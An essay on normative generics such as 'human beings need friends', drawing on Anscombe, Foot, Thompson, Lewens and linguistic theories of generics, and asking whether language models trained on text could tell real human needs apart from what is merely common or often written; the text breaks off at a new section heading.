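# Normative generics about the human life form: can language models recover them from text?

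## The question: what humans need, what they do, and what is written about them

A normative generic, such as "Human beings need friends," is a sentence about how members of a kind should be, regardless of how many of them are that way. Philosophers in a tradition going back to Aristotle think that some of these sentences both describe human beings as a kind of living thing, as a field guide describes bobcats, and set a standard for individual people. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text in which such sentences are common. It is an open question whether the models can learn from that text what humans need, or only what people tend to do and what they tend to write.

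The stock example comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that man as a species has a certain number of teeth, and that nobody would arrive at that number by averaging over actual men. She gave no figure, but First Things' *Humans Have Teeth and Other Moral Statements* (2012) gives the usual thirty-two. Not all humans have thirty-two teeth, and the average is lower, because hardly anyone grows more than thirty-two and many people have lost a few. Yet people who say that humans have thirty-two teeth do not take it back when they meet a boxer with nineteen. They say that the boxer is missing some, which they would not say of a hen, although hens have no teeth.

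Linguists call a sentence of this sort a generic. It generalises about a kind without specifying how many members it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives a test for this: "all of them" and "most of them" can answer the question "how many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" cannot. A large share of members is neither necessary nor sufficient for a true generic. English speakers accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than ninety per cent of humans are.

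But the fact that the statement about teeth is a generic doesn't explain why the boxer is missing something and a tick without Lyme disease isn't. Anscombe's successors explain the difference by appeal to an organism's life form, the kind of living thing it is, which they take to determine what its parts and activities count as. The philosopher Michael Thompson developed this idea in the most detail. In *The Representation of Life*, Thompson (1995) argued that nobody can describe even a single organism as alive without some idea of its life form. A later appendix to the essay gives cell division as an example. A bacterium reproduces when it divides, but when a cell in a human body divides by much the same steps, the person is growing or healing rather than reproducing. An observer could not tell which of these is happening from the chemistry alone.

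A life form also brings a standard with it. Thompson, in *Apprehending Human Form*, asks the reader to imagine a jellyfish expert who finds a strange specimen on a distant reef, with stunted tentacles and too many mouths. She takes it for a badly deformed member of a species she knows. Then she finds another like it, and another, and a whole reef of them further south, and realises that she has found a new species. Her first specimen was perfectly sound apart from perhaps a few broken tentacles. Nothing about the animal has changed between her two verdicts, only the kind she measures it against. A standard of this sort, which a life form sets for its own members, is a natural norm. (Generics can carry other norms too. "Boys don't cry" is a normative generic, and what stands behind it is a social expectation.)

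A need here is what a member of a life form must have or do to live well as one of its kind, whether or not it wants the thing or usually gets it. Anscombe's example was an organism's need for its environment, which means only that the organism won't flourish without it, not that anybody wants it to have it. She thought the step from what a plant is to what it needs "not at all fishy". Human needs are harder to list, but people have tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* quotes a list from a 1977 paper on euthanasia by Foot, another British philosopher of this school. On her account, a man whose life has the minimum of basic human goods is not driven to work far beyond his capacity, has the support of a family or community, can more or less satisfy his hunger, has hopes for the future and can lie down to rest at night.

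Anscombe had argued that the special moral sense of "ought" was intelligible only to people who believed in a divine lawgiver, and she considered what philosophers might put in the lawgiver's place. She rejected the norms of a society because they can be bad, and laws of nature because they might lead somebody to eat the weaker. She then turned to the virtues, suggesting that perhaps the human species "has" justice and courage in the way it has its teeth, though she added that a norm of this kind is no longer a law. Foot developed the suggestion into a theory in *Natural Goodness* (2001), in which vice is a natural defect in a human being, as blindness is.

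If Foot is right, goodness in humans rests on facts about their life form, and a system that could learn those facts from text would have a way to learn ethics other than copying the moral opinions it finds there. Her view is open to serious doubt. Levy (2009) allows that Foot's theory may capture some sort of goodness but denies that it can support an account of what people have reason to do, and *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist* argues that nobody in the tradition has yet shown how the norms of a species could govern a power of reason. Part of the question still matters if Foot is wrong about virtue, because humans would still have needs, such as sleep, that a system advising them should know about.

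### Three things that come apart

A learner who collects sentences about people may learn what people need, what they commonly do, or what is commonly said about them. These are easy to confuse because they usually go together. People need sleep, nearly all of them sleep every night, and they often write about it. But each can occur without the other two.

Human beings need iodine. Many people who lived far from the sea got too little of it before producers began adding it to salt, and hardly anyone mentions it outside a chemistry lesson or a clinic.

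People cross their legs when they sit down. This behaviour is very common, but few writers record it, and a person who never does it is no worse off.

Advice columnists often write that "every man needs a good suit." Most men alive probably don't own one, and despite the word "needs," the human life form doesn't require one.

That last example rules out the shortcut of searching the text for the word "need". People write that they need a coffee, a holiday or a new phone. Anscombe pointed out that a machine needs oil, in that it runs badly without it, and the word works the same way with any purpose somebody happens to have. A man may need a suit for a job interview, but it does not follow that he needs one as a human being.

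Cases where human needs, human behavior and what is written about humans all agree are useless as a test. If a model affirms that humans need sleep, it may have learned something about human life, but it may only have learned that nearly everybody sleeps, or its training text may have included the sentence many times. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to compare properties that match in prevalence, which is the share of a kind's members that have the property, and in how often text mentions them. Friends and phones make a plausible pair, because most adults have both and people write about both at length. An adult without a phone has a practical problem, perhaps a serious one, but Foot and most other people would say that an adult without a friend lacks something that belongs to a good human life.

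### What a language model learns from

Training comes in two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers give the model a corpus, which today means trillions of words of web pages, books, articles and code, and train it to predict the next piece of text. The pieces are called tokens, and a token is a word or part of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure then compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

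loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the text reads "a healthy adult has thirty-two" and the next token is "teeth". A model that gave "teeth" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. After each batch of text, the procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to values that would have made the loss smaller. Pretraining consists entirely of repeating this process over the whole corpus.

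The formula doesn't refer to truth or needs. A model gets a low loss by matching the way people write, and people write about what they find worth mentioning, so the corpus will contain few leg-crossers and many suits. (Researchers call this gap between what happens and what gets mentioned reporting bias.) Generics are common in speech, according to Cohen's *Genericity* (2022), and as far as anyone knows every human language has them. But the corpus mostly lacks a mark to show which generics state natural norms. *The Representation of Life* states that the form of words is never enough to show this. "The domestic cat has four legs" is natural history, but "The domestic cat has three legs", said in an alarmed voice, is about one particular cat, Tibbles. A human listener uses the tone, the setting and what she already knows about cats, while a model has only the surrounding words.

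Those surrounding words may still carry a good deal of information, because writers draw consequences from generics as well as stating them. For example, they pity a man who eats every Christmas dinner alone, but not one who sits with his feet flat on the floor. A model that correctly predicts which man writers pity has learned something beyond how often each kind of man occurs. Experiments are needed to show how much it has learned, because the prediction objective doesn't settle this.

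The second stage is post-training. A model that has only been pretrained, often called a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. So developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. People or other models then rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. The chatbots that the public uses have all gone through some version of this process.

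Post-training shapes a model's answers, so they can't be credited to the pretraining corpus alone. A chatbot asked whether human beings need friends will very likely give a warm yes. That answer might come from patterns in the corpus, but it might also come from the people who wrote the example answers, from raters who marked down anything that sounded cold about loneliness, or from a company's written guidelines on how its product should talk. A better method is to give the same items to the same model before and after tuning, and to look at the probabilities the base model assigns to competing continuations instead of at its answers. This method is still imperfect because recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output, so one model's tuning affects another model's pretraining.

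### What it would take to recover a need from text

A model recovers human needs from text if, in both its judgments and its inferences, it can distinguish them from non-needs that are equally prevalent and mentioned equally often. We divide this into abilities of increasing difficulty because a model could easily have one and lack the next.

1. It repeats true need sentences. Given the words "human beings need", the model continues with food, rest or company, and it would probably reproduce most of Foot's list. This is weak evidence. A well-worn sentence comes back whether it is true or not, and "every man needs a good suit" will come back too. Anscombe's teeth are no better as a test item, because philosophers have quoted them so often that a model may simply have memorised the passage.

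2. It tells need sentences from sentences about things that are just as common or that people state just as often. The model treats friends and phones differently, and it does not promote right-handedness to a human norm on the strength of a ninety per cent majority.

3. It draws the right inferences. *The Representation of Life* offers a simple rule. From "the S is F" and "this S is not F", infer that this S is defective in that it is not F. The essay contrasts this with a rule for mere oddness: from "most A's are F" and "this A is not F", infer only that this A is odd. A left-handed child is unusual, and a child who cannot see has a defect of sight. With needs the conclusion is often deprivation, and it should hold up when the numbers change. If half a city sleeps four hours a night, the sleepless half is no less deprived for having company. The inference should also stop at the boundary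 of the kind. Thompson's example is a house cat that cannot see a tomato ripen, in which there is nothing to remark on, though there would be in its owner.

4. It is right where the text is wrong. Thompson mentions the binding of Chinese women's feet as a case of forcible deformation. Imagine a corpus that comes mostly from admirers of the custom, who write again and again that a girl needs small feet. Bound feet would then be common, approved of and much discussed, and a model that went by any of those signs would get the human foot wrong. To get it right, the model would have to set the praise against whatever else the corpus contained about pain, and about women who could not walk far.

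Only the second and third of these abilities, telling needs apart and reasoning from them, make up recovery as defined above. Repetition falls short of it. Correcting the text goes further, and would matter most to anyone hoping a model could do more than repeat the moral opinions of its sources.

It is also the hardest to score, since the experimenter has to know on independent grounds that the text is wrong. Medicine provides those grounds for feet and iodine. There is less evidence to use for friendship, and there may be too little for justice. Thompson recalls that Callicles and Thrasymachus, two characters in Plato's dialogues, hold that ordinary justice is mere convention and that taking it seriously is a vice in a human being. On their view, nearly everything written in favour of justice is mistaken in the way that praise of bound feet is. A model that agreed with them would fail the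 test only if the experimenter already had good reason to think them wrong, and counting the texts on each side cannot supply that reason.

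## Why statements about a life form are not statistics

Counting texts cannot settle whether people need justice, and Michael Thompson thinks that counting people would not settle it either. His reason applies to other life forms too. When a naturalist writes that the bobcat breeds in spring, she is not reporting how many bobcats do so, and no statistic could replace her sentence. Thompson calls such statements natural-historical judgments and the sentences that express them Aristotelian categoricals. If he is right, a learner could know how many humans do each thing that humans do and still not understand any Aristotelian categorical about humans.

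### The voice of the nature documentary

The clearest example in *The Representation of Life* is a nature film. The camera follows one mother bobcat and her three cubs through a single spring while a narrator explains that the female bobcat has two to four cubs when the snow melts and nurses them for several weeks. If the cubs die of distemper in June, the film-maker can shoot the summer scenes with another family without deceiving anyone, because her subject is the bobcat as a kind of animal. The substitution would be deceptive if she had promised a biography of the first family.

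The narrator's present tense is also unusual. A zookeeper might say that one bobcat had three cubs last spring. The narrator says that bobcats as a kind have their cubs in the spring, and she would use the present tense even if the film aired in December. "Spring" in her sentence means a stage in the bobcat's year, not a date. English has a past tense for such statements, which people use for dodos, but Thompson thinks somebody could master natural history without it. By contrast, nobody could understand "the raindrop is falling" without understanding what it would be for the fall to be over.

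As with Tibbles the cat, the wording alone doesn't show whether a description is about a kind or an individual. A field guide may describe a kind with "Four legs. Black fur. Nocturnal" beside a drawing, and a wanted poster may describe one man in the same clipped style, with "Blond hair. Six feet tall" beside a photograph.

Judgments about a member of a kind also depend on judgments about the kind. In Thompson's example, a biologist dissects a jellyfish that has never bred and now never will. She can still identify its reproductive organs because she knows how the kind reproduces, which she learned by watching other members. Thompson compares her to a linguist who can report that a man has just said that snow is falling only because she knows what the words mean in his language, which she learned by listening to other speakers.

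Thompson extends this to a case in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a particle-for-particle duplicate of him. He holds that the duplicate would not be alive and would have no arms, because without a life form nothing settles whether those limbs are rather weak arms, deformed legs or damaged wings. Many readers will reject this, since the duplicate would presumably move and talk like a living person. But they can still accept the point about the jellyfish, that what a part is, and whether it is in good order, depends on the kind of animal it belongs to.

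### Four translations that fail

If an Aristotelian categorical were shorthand for a more familiar kind of general statement, a learner could use that kind of statement instead. *The Representation of Life* examines the possible equivalents.

"All" is the easiest quantifier to rule out. Human beings shed their milk teeth, but some adults keep one or two, and a boy who has one kicked out in a fight has not shed it. Nobody corrects the statement because of these exceptions.

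A statement about a life form can be true even if it doesn't hold for most of its members, although Aristotle himself wrote of what holds "for the most part". The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, yet most mayflies die long before they can breed. Thompson gives a similar example with the umbrella jelly, a species he invented. Its egg develops into a polyp, and the polyp into the adult form, the medusa. This is a true account of the life cycle even though each adult lays hundreds of eggs and the population stays about the same size from one generation to the next, so only one or two in every few hundred eggs can complete it.

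Short-sightedness is a human example. In several East Asian cities most teenagers now have it when they leave school, but opticians there still treat blurred distance vision as a fault to correct.

A further argument against "most" concerns what follows from what. From "the bobcat breeds in spring" and "the bobcat hunts at dusk", a reader may infer that the bobcat breeds in spring and hunts at dusk. In general:

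S's are F. S's are G. Therefore S's are both F and G.

"Most" does not allow this. Suppose that 60 villagers in 100 own a dog and 60 own a bicycle. Forty have no dog, and all forty of them could be bicycle owners, which leaves only 20 people with both. If a share p of a kind is F and a share q is G, then

smallest possible share that is both F and G = max(0, p + q − 1)

so two majorities can overlap in a minority.

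The gap widens each time the rule is applied. If each of the thirty-two adult teeth is in place in 95 per cent of people, and tooth losses are independent of one another, then only 0.95 to the power 32, or about 19 per cent, of people have all thirty-two, although each statement about a single tooth is true of nearly everybody. A human natural history would also cover bones, organs, enzymes and the stages of growing up. With 2,300 independent features, each present in 99 per cent of people, we would expect fewer than one person in eight billion to have them all. Real features aren't independent, so these figures are only an illustration. Thompson's comment is "nobody's perfect". The full natural history of a kind is true of the kind even though very probably no member, living or dead, has every feature it describes.

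The rule for combining these statements needs some care. "Bobcats give birth to cubs" and "bobcats father cubs" both sound true, but no bobcat does both. Thompson's narrator avoids this problem by speaking of the female bobcat, and his jelly is an egg first and a medusa later, so the rule works only after someone has sorted the predicates by sex and stage of life. Statements with "all" also obey the rule, so it doesn't by itself distinguish natural-historical judgments. These judgments are unusual because they tolerate exceptions, as statements with "most" do, but can still be combined, as statements with "all" can. Thompson does not claim this for every generic, because he suspects that linguists use the term for a mixture of different things.

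The phrase "other things equal", which philosophers of science often use, relies on the knowledge it is meant to analyse. To say that bobcats breed in spring unless something interferes, one has to know what counts as interference. Newborn bobcat cubs die if their mother leaves them alone and grow if she nurses them. Somebody who knew nothing about bobcats might think the nursing was the interference, because an outside body arrives and changes what the cubs would otherwise have done. Knowing that it isn't requires some natural history, namely that bobcat cubs, unlike caterpillars, can't feed themselves as soon as they are born.

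Adding "under normal conditions" doesn't solve the problem either. "Water is a liquid" assumes room temperature, but only because of where people live. Nothing about water makes 20 degrees more normal for it than minus 20. In contrast, the conditions under which bobcats breed are part of how bobcats live. Perhaps they breed only if a certain hormone rises in late winter, and perhaps it rises only at a certain altitude. A biologist who found this out would be learning more about the bobcat's life, rather than qualifying her statement about breeding. Similarly, human infants learn to speak if somebody talks to them, and talking to infants is also part of human life.

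The last candidate comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who suggested that "the horse is a four-legged animal" might mean that all properly constituted horses have four legs. If "properly constituted" means that a vet would pass the horse as sound, the reading is too weak, because natural history includes many things that a vet doesn't check and that plenty of sound horses never do. If it means that the horse is perfect, or as a horse should be in every respect, there are probably no such horses. Any statement about all the members of an empty class is true, so "all perfect horses have six legs" would also be true.

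Thompson concludes that natural history explains norms, rather than the reverse. A natural history consists of plain statements of fact, and norms appear when somebody measures an individual against it. Paraphrasing "the horse has four legs" as "every horse ought to have four legs" leaves the norm unexplained. In some moods people would also agree that every cockroach ought to be killed, but that "ought" concerns human convenience. To exclude this sense, one has to add that the horse ought to have four legs considering that it is a horse. The word "every" then adds nothing, and the sentence just connects a kind to a predicate through a norm that nobody has explained.

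These are good arguments against the four translations, but they don't rule out every translation. Thompson gives evolution only a sentence or two, remarking that natural-historical judgments are not hypotheses about the past. Many philosophers of biology think a heart is for pumping blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. Thompson's defenders answer that William Harvey understood what the heart does two centuries before Darwin. But people also understood a good deal about water before anybody knew it was H₂O, so Harvey's ignorance of selection doesn't settle what a function is.

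Thompson grants that many of the features described in a natural history must belong to many individuals. He denies only that any particular statement must be true of some minimum number or proportion of individuals.

### From natural history to need

Thompson sorts the judgments that a naturalist makes into five forms. Applied to an invented child, Ana, and the human capacity for language, they look like this:

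| Form of judgment | Example |
|---|---|
| A. Life-form attribution | Ana is a human being. |
| B. Natural-historical judgment | Human beings learn a language in early childhood. |
| C. Vital description of an individual | Ana is babbling. |
| D. Natural goodness or defect in an individual | Ana's capacity for language is sound. |
| E. Natural standard for the kind | A human being who cannot learn any language is defective in that respect. |

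Ana's noises count as babbling because human infants learn to speak by babbling, so C already relies on A and B. E restates B as a standard, and D applies that standard to Ana.

The step from natural history to defect needs a restriction. Philippa Foot proposed that only features with a role in the life of the species ground a norm, and for plants and animals she meant a role in keeping themselves alive or in reproducing. Blue tits have a round blue patch on the head. By Thompson's simple rule, a blue tit without the patch would be defective, but Foot took the patch to play no part in the bird's life and concluded that nothing is wrong with a tit that lacks it. A peacock's tail does have a role, because he displays it to attract a mate. Levy explains that Foot meant a feature's general role, not its effect on a given day, so a slow deer is defective even on a day when a swift one runs into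 a trap. The benefit need not go to the individual, so something is wrong with a honeybee that finds nectar but does not dance to lead the rest of the hive to it.

Foot's example of the blue tit may have been a poor choice. In the late 1990s ornithologists reported that the bird's blue patch reflects ultraviolet light, which blue tits can see, and that it seems to affect their choice of mates. If so, a dull patch is a defect after all. Her principle still holds, but the example shows why it is risky to infer norms from sentences alone. "Blue tits have a blue patch" reads the same whether or not it grounds a norm, so one has to find out what the patch does.

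*Foot's Grammar of Goodness* explains that for Foot this kind of goodness is autonomous, because it depends directly on how an individual relates to its life form and not on what onlookers want. Thompson mentions a St. Bernard that wins prizes at a congress of St. Bernards although it is badly deformed as a dog.

Needs enter when one asks what all this functioning depends on. Anscombe took from Aristotle a sense of "necessary" in which a thing is necessary because some good cannot come about without it. Foot adopted her name for it, "Aristotelian necessity", and applied it to the water that plants must have and to the hunting in packs that wolves must do. The necessity is not that of a physical law, since a plant can easily go without water, and withers. Nor is it a matter of how many plants get any. In Ana's case the reasoning goes like this:

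1. Human beings learn a language in early childhood.
2. Much of the rest of their life depends on it. They use it to learn from their elders, to ask for help and to make agreements.
3. They learn it only from people who use one with them.
4. So a human child needs people who talk or sign with it.
5. Nobody talked or signed with Ana, so she went without something she needed.
6. If she grows up without language as a result, she lacks a power that belongs to human life.

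According to the fifth step, the fault lies in Ana's circumstances, not in Ana. If she had grown up in a house full of people who talked and still not learned to speak or sign, the fault would lie in her capacity for language. The argument uses no statistics, so it would hold no matter how common such neglect became.

A trait can be common in a population without belonging to the human life form. *The Representation of Life* distinguishes language, which does belong to that form, from particular languages such as Finnish and Old Irish, which are products of history. Nearly everybody in Helsinki speaks Finnish, and a newcomer who doesn't will have practical difficulties, but this is not a defect in her as a human being. A learner that relied on prevalence in Helsinki would not distinguish speaking Finnish from having language.

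The argument depends mostly on the second and third steps, which are causal claims that people can investigate. The second step is harder to fill in for friendship. A person can eat, sleep and raise children without friends, so anyone who calls friendship a human need must think a good human life involves more than staying alive and reproducing. Foot held this view, but evidence about how friendship affects blood pressure would not be enough to establish it.

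### What makes one natural history truer than another

A critic could accept almost all of this as a description of how people think but deny that it describes anything else. Lewens (2020) takes roughly that position in *Species Natures*. Foot and Thompson hold that neither statistics nor evolutionary history decides whether a natural-historical judgment is true, and Lewens asks what is left to decide it. Suppose one naturalist writes that the human being lives to 60, and another that the human being lives to 110. Hardly anyone reaches 110, but the second naturalist can attribute that to widespread defect, and on Thompson's view the average lifespan doesn't refute her. Eckert (2025) makes a related complaint that people who appeal to human nature in ethics often underestimate how much people disagree about what is natural.

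Defenders of Foot and Thompson replied to Lewens in 2023. They hold that a natural-historical judgment is true when organisms of that kind exist and have the parts and processes it describes. For example, biologists found by examining zebras that a zebra's kidneys balance the fluid in its body and do not store its sperm. Anyone who insists that the judgment must rest on either statistics or evolutionary history, they argue, assumes from the start that Thompson is wrong. They also argue that no exact figure for the human lifespan is right. There is a range of sound human lifespans, just as sound sea otters have anywhere from 600,000 to a million hairs per square inch. Four years would fall outside that range even if a catastrophe made four the average, because four-year-old humans have not finished growing.

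This reply is convincing for kidneys, but less clearly so for harder cases. Lewens's best one is infanticide among chimpanzees. He imagines two naturalists who disagree over whether killing newborns is characteristic of the species. The defenders answer with later fieldwork. In 1999 researchers had found the killings too varied to explain with confidence. In 2020 another team published 24 years of observations from the Budongo Forest in Uganda and compared four explanations by their predictions. If the killers were after meat, for example, they should eat the whole body and take infants of either sex. The evidence best fitted the explanation that a male who kills an infant can father one of his own sooner, because the mother does not ovulate while she is nursing. The defenders conclude that observation can narrow down questions that Lewens thought might have no answer even in principle.

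Observation did narrow down how killing infants benefits the male. But suppose we add "male chimpanzees kill infants so that they can reproduce sooner" to the chimpanzee's natural history. The killing has a role in reproduction, so it passes Foot's test, and by Thompson's rule a male who leaves infants alone is defective. We need a reason to leave the statement out, and the fieldwork doesn't provide one, since the mother's nursing and the male's killing both serve somebody's reproduction. People disagree about human jealousy and revenge in much the same way, and the reply to Lewens doesn't cover ethics. It answers him on anatomy and physiology, but leaves much of his case unanswered on conduct, where the arguments about human needs are fiercest.

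The fieldwork also relied on counts of who killed whom, and its winning hypothesis came from the theory of sexual selection. This is compatible with Thompson's claim, which is about what the judgments mean, not the evidence for them. It is also encouraging for anyone who wants to learn natural history from data, because numbers can be evidence for a statement that isn't about numbers.

Lewens draws a second problem from psychological work on "folk essentialism", the tendency to expect members of a category to share hidden features that make them what they are. This bias isn't confined to how people think about animals. People may also take a caste system to be fixed by nature when it has a long social history. So perhaps talk of life forms seems unavoidable because of how human minds work, and would seem so even if there were no life forms. The 2023 reply concentrates on Lewens's other objections.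 A defender could say that Thompson's judgments are about what hearts and nursing mothers observably do, and involve no hidden essence. That seems fair for hearts, but it is less reassuring about the many written generics on caste or sex, which their writers found as obvious as the statements in a field guide.

Lewens's third objection concerns Thompson's claim that nobody can describe organisms without some idea of their life form. He grants this but denies that it shows that life forms exist. He imagines an embryologist faced with a vast number of eggs and embryos, many of which die early or develop in unusual ways. She can't explain every outcome, so she treats some as the proper end-points of development and organises her research around those. In Lewens's view, she has projected these end-points onto nature, and however useful they are to her, the world contains only individual organisms,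 which vary enormously.

The defenders point out that "egg" and "embryo" already name stages in a life cycle. An embryologist who identifies something as an egg or an embryo is therefore already using the idea of a life form, which she is supposed to invent only later. This seems right to me as a criticism of the view that organisms are real and life forms are not. It doesn't answer a more thorough sceptic, who thinks the distinction between living and non-living things is also a projection. The defenders admit this, and say that such a sceptic has the burden of proof.

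Lewens (2024) returned to the subject in *Why Human Nature Matters and The Quest for Human Nature*, a review of two books. He argued that a field guide is the wrong model for the nature of any species, because guides list traits that are easy to see and that tell one species from another. The ability to learn from others matters enormously in human life, but it is hard to observe in the field and many other animals have it too. Thompson had already addressed this point in a footnote, explaining that he borrows the form of the guide's sentences and that a natural history can include traits that are no use for identification.

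In the same review, Lewens asks a harder question, which is whether a rough account of human nature that described what most humans are like, most of the time, would leave anything out. It would leave out the inference to defect, because facts about the majority support only Thompson's rule for oddness. This doesn't matter to someone who has no use for the idea of natural defect. But doctors use the idea, as the example of the short-sighted teenagers shows, and so does anyone who thinks that Ana went without something she needed and that the newcomer in Helsinki did not.

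### What there is to learn

If Thompson is right, a learner needs more than a list of sentences about humans with a frequency for each. It also needs to represent how the sentences are related, so that it can tell which features the others depend on. It has to treat Ana's silence as a lack in her life rather than as evidence against "human beings learn a language", and to combine statements about humans without assuming that any one person satisfies them all.

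Text does contain material for this, especially where writers explain what something is for. Thompson points out that such explanations follow their own logic when they concern a kind. If a plant has blossoms of a certain shape in order that insects should spread its pollen, then insects do spread its pollen. A man who steps behind a pillar to avoid a professor he owes a paper may fail to avoid her. A reader who draws the first inference and not the second has grasped something about natural history that no count of blossoms would supply. (Thompson also thinks that humans know some things about their own form without observing anybody, which would give human readers a source that a machine lacks.)

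If Lewens is right that the facts leave some natural histories undecided, the learner's task is unchanged for language and sleep, but there may be no single answer to recover for the contested parts of human life. Several accounts of what people need from one another could each be coherent and fit all the observations. A model's output that favored one account would match only some of its sources, and an experimenter who marked it correct would be recording her own agreement with those sources.

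If projectivism is true, life forms are a way in which people organise what they see, and human writing is an excellent place to learn them because it is full of examples of people doing this. But there would then be less basis for correcting the writing when it is wrong. Researchers could use a model to show that the praise of bound feet fits badly with other things people write, but not to find out what the human foot is like apart from how people choose to describe it.

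If statements about the human life form only roughly describe what most humans are like, a model has to estimate how common things are from text that mentions them unevenly. That is difficult, and the estimates would give the model no basis for treating friends and phones differently. To distinguish them, the model would have to learn what happens to people who go without each.

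## What linguists say generic sentences mean

Thompson suspected that generic sentences were of several kinds, with his natural-historical judgments as one kind. Most linguists and philosophers of language have looked for a single account of what generics mean. Such an account would help a learner with only text, because the learner could apply the same rule to "ravens are black" and "humans need companionship".

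English speakers accept "ravens are black", "ducks lay eggs" and "mosquitoes carry malaria". According to *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024), nearly all ravens are black, but only adult female ducks lay eggs, and fewer than 1 per cent of mosquitoes carry malaria. Yet *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) points out that speakers reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are. No minimum percentage explains which of these sentences speakers accept. Some generics seem to allow no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "dogs are mammals", which would be false if even one dog were not a mammal.

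### An unspoken "generally"

The standard view is that a generic contains a silent word, which linguists write as Gen and which works roughly like "generally". Kirkpatrick and Sterken give this formula for "a lion has a tail":

Gen[x](lion(x); ∃y[tail(y) ∧ has(x, y)])

The sentence "Lions have tails" can be analyzed as meaning that if x is a lion, then, typically, x has a tail. The restrictor, "x is a lion", fixes which cases the sentence is about, and the matrix, "x has a tail", gives what typically holds in those cases.

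No known language has a word that means just what Gen means, so linguists need some other reason to believe in it. One reason is that some sentences have two generic readings. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Generic Excluded Middle*, gives the example "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific". The sentence can be about typhoons, meaning that this is where they come from, or about this part of the Pacific, meaning that typhoons form there, though they may also form in many other places. The formula can express both readings because either the typhoons or the place can go in the restrictor. Sentences with a spoken "generally" are often ambiguous in the same way.

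So far Gen is only a label for whatever makes these sentences generic, and theories disagree about what that is. Two examples are useful for comparing the theories.

"The mayfly breeds before dying" is true although most mayflies die too young to breed. A good account of generic sentences should explain why it is true in terms of the mayfly's life cycle.

The verb "need" is what makes "humans need companionship" difficult to analyze. If everybody needs companionship, including lonely people, then "all humans need companionship" is also true, and it hardly matters how many exceptions the generic operator Gen allows. An account of the sentence has to cover a hermit who has no company and says he wants none.

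### Probabilities and thresholds

The linguist Ariel Cohen takes Gen to express a probability. "Ravens are black" is true if a raven picked at random is more likely than not to be black. More exactly, "Ks are F" is true if

P(F | K and A) > 0.5

where A limits the calculation to members of the kind that have F or one of its alternatives. The alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of producing young, such as bearing them live. So the calculation leaves out drakes and ducklings, and nearly all the ducks that remain lay eggs. For sentences like the one about malaria, Cohen has a second reading, on which the sentence is true if a mosquito is likelier to carry malaria than other insects are. His probabilities are long-run ones. They concern what would happen if things went on as they have so far, so a freak year for ravens wouldn't change the result.

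By this formula, "Canadians are right-handed" should be true, since the probability that a Canadian is right-handed is 0.9, which is more than 0.5. Cohen adds that the probability must be about the same in every salient subgroup of the kind. This explains why "people are over three years old" sounds wrong, because babies are an obvious subgroup and none are over three. But it doesn't rule out "Canadians are right-handed", because the proportion is roughly the same in every province. The only obvious subgroup that would break the pattern is left-handed Canadians, and if that subgroup counts, then white ravens should count against "ravens are black".

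Cohen's formula handles mayflies as it handles ducks. It correctly makes "Mayflies breed shortly before they die" true, because nearly all mayflies that breed at all do so then. But that reason is doubtful. Trout can spawn in several different years. Suppose pollution killed every trout within a day of its first spawning, in every river, for the foreseeable future. Nearly all trout that spawned would then do so shortly before dying, so the formula would treat them like mayflies. A biologist would say that breeding shortly before death is part of how mayflies live, but that in trout it is an effect of the pollution.

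The psychologists Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman keep the idea of a minimum share but let it vary. On their account a generic means that the prevalence p is above some threshold θ, and the listener has to guess both. Bayes' rule gives her estimate:

P(p, θ | generic) ∝ P(p) × P(θ) × [p > θ]

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the bracket equals 1 if p is above θ and 0 if it isn't. P(p) is what the listener expected before she heard the sentence, judging by other kinds. If she thinks every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then a prevalence of p exceeds a share p of the thresholds, and the formula reduces to

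P(p | generic) ∝ P(p) × p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener thinks that in 98 of every 100 kinds of insect no members carry malaria, and that in the other two kinds 1 per cent do. She then hears "mosquitoes carry malaria". The weight for a prevalence of zero is 0.98 × 0 = 0, and the weight for a prevalence of 1 per cent is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. The second weight is tiny, but it is the only one above zero, so her probability that mosquitoes are one of the two kinds that carry malaria rises from 0.02 to 1.

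Suppose a listener hears "Canadians are right-handed" and already expects any nation to be 88, 90 or 92 per cent right-handed, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying each probability by its percentage gives weights of 0.22, 0.45 and 0.23. Dividing these by their total of 0.9 gives about 0.24, 0.5 and 0.26, which are almost the same as her original probabilities.

A speaker therefore has good reason to tell her about mosquitoes but none to tell her about Canadians. In the simplest version of the model, the speaker either says the generic or stays silent, and the chance of each is proportional to the probability the listener would then assign to the true prevalence. For the mosquitoes, the chance of choosing the generic is 1/(1 + 0.02), or about 98 per cent. For the Canadians, if the true prevalence is 90 per cent, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50 per cent. This explains why the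 Canadian sentence is pointless, but not why people say it is false.

The model is attractive for a learner that has only text, because it shows how one sentence can be informative to somebody who has never seen a mosquito. It also handles the mayfly sentence. Few animals die within a day or so of breeding, so the sentence would be informative even if only one mayfly in a hundred lived long enough to breed. But suppose a fungus infects one mayfly in a hundred and no other insect. The model would assign the same numbers to "Mayflies catch this fungus", which would probably sound true as well. The calculation doesn't reflect the fact that a mayfly that cannot breed has something wrong with it, while one that escapes the fungus does not. Tessler and Goodman allow p to be the prevalence that a speaker expects in future cases, so her knowledge of causes can affect it, but that knowledge has to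 come from outside the model.

### Normal members and default generalisations

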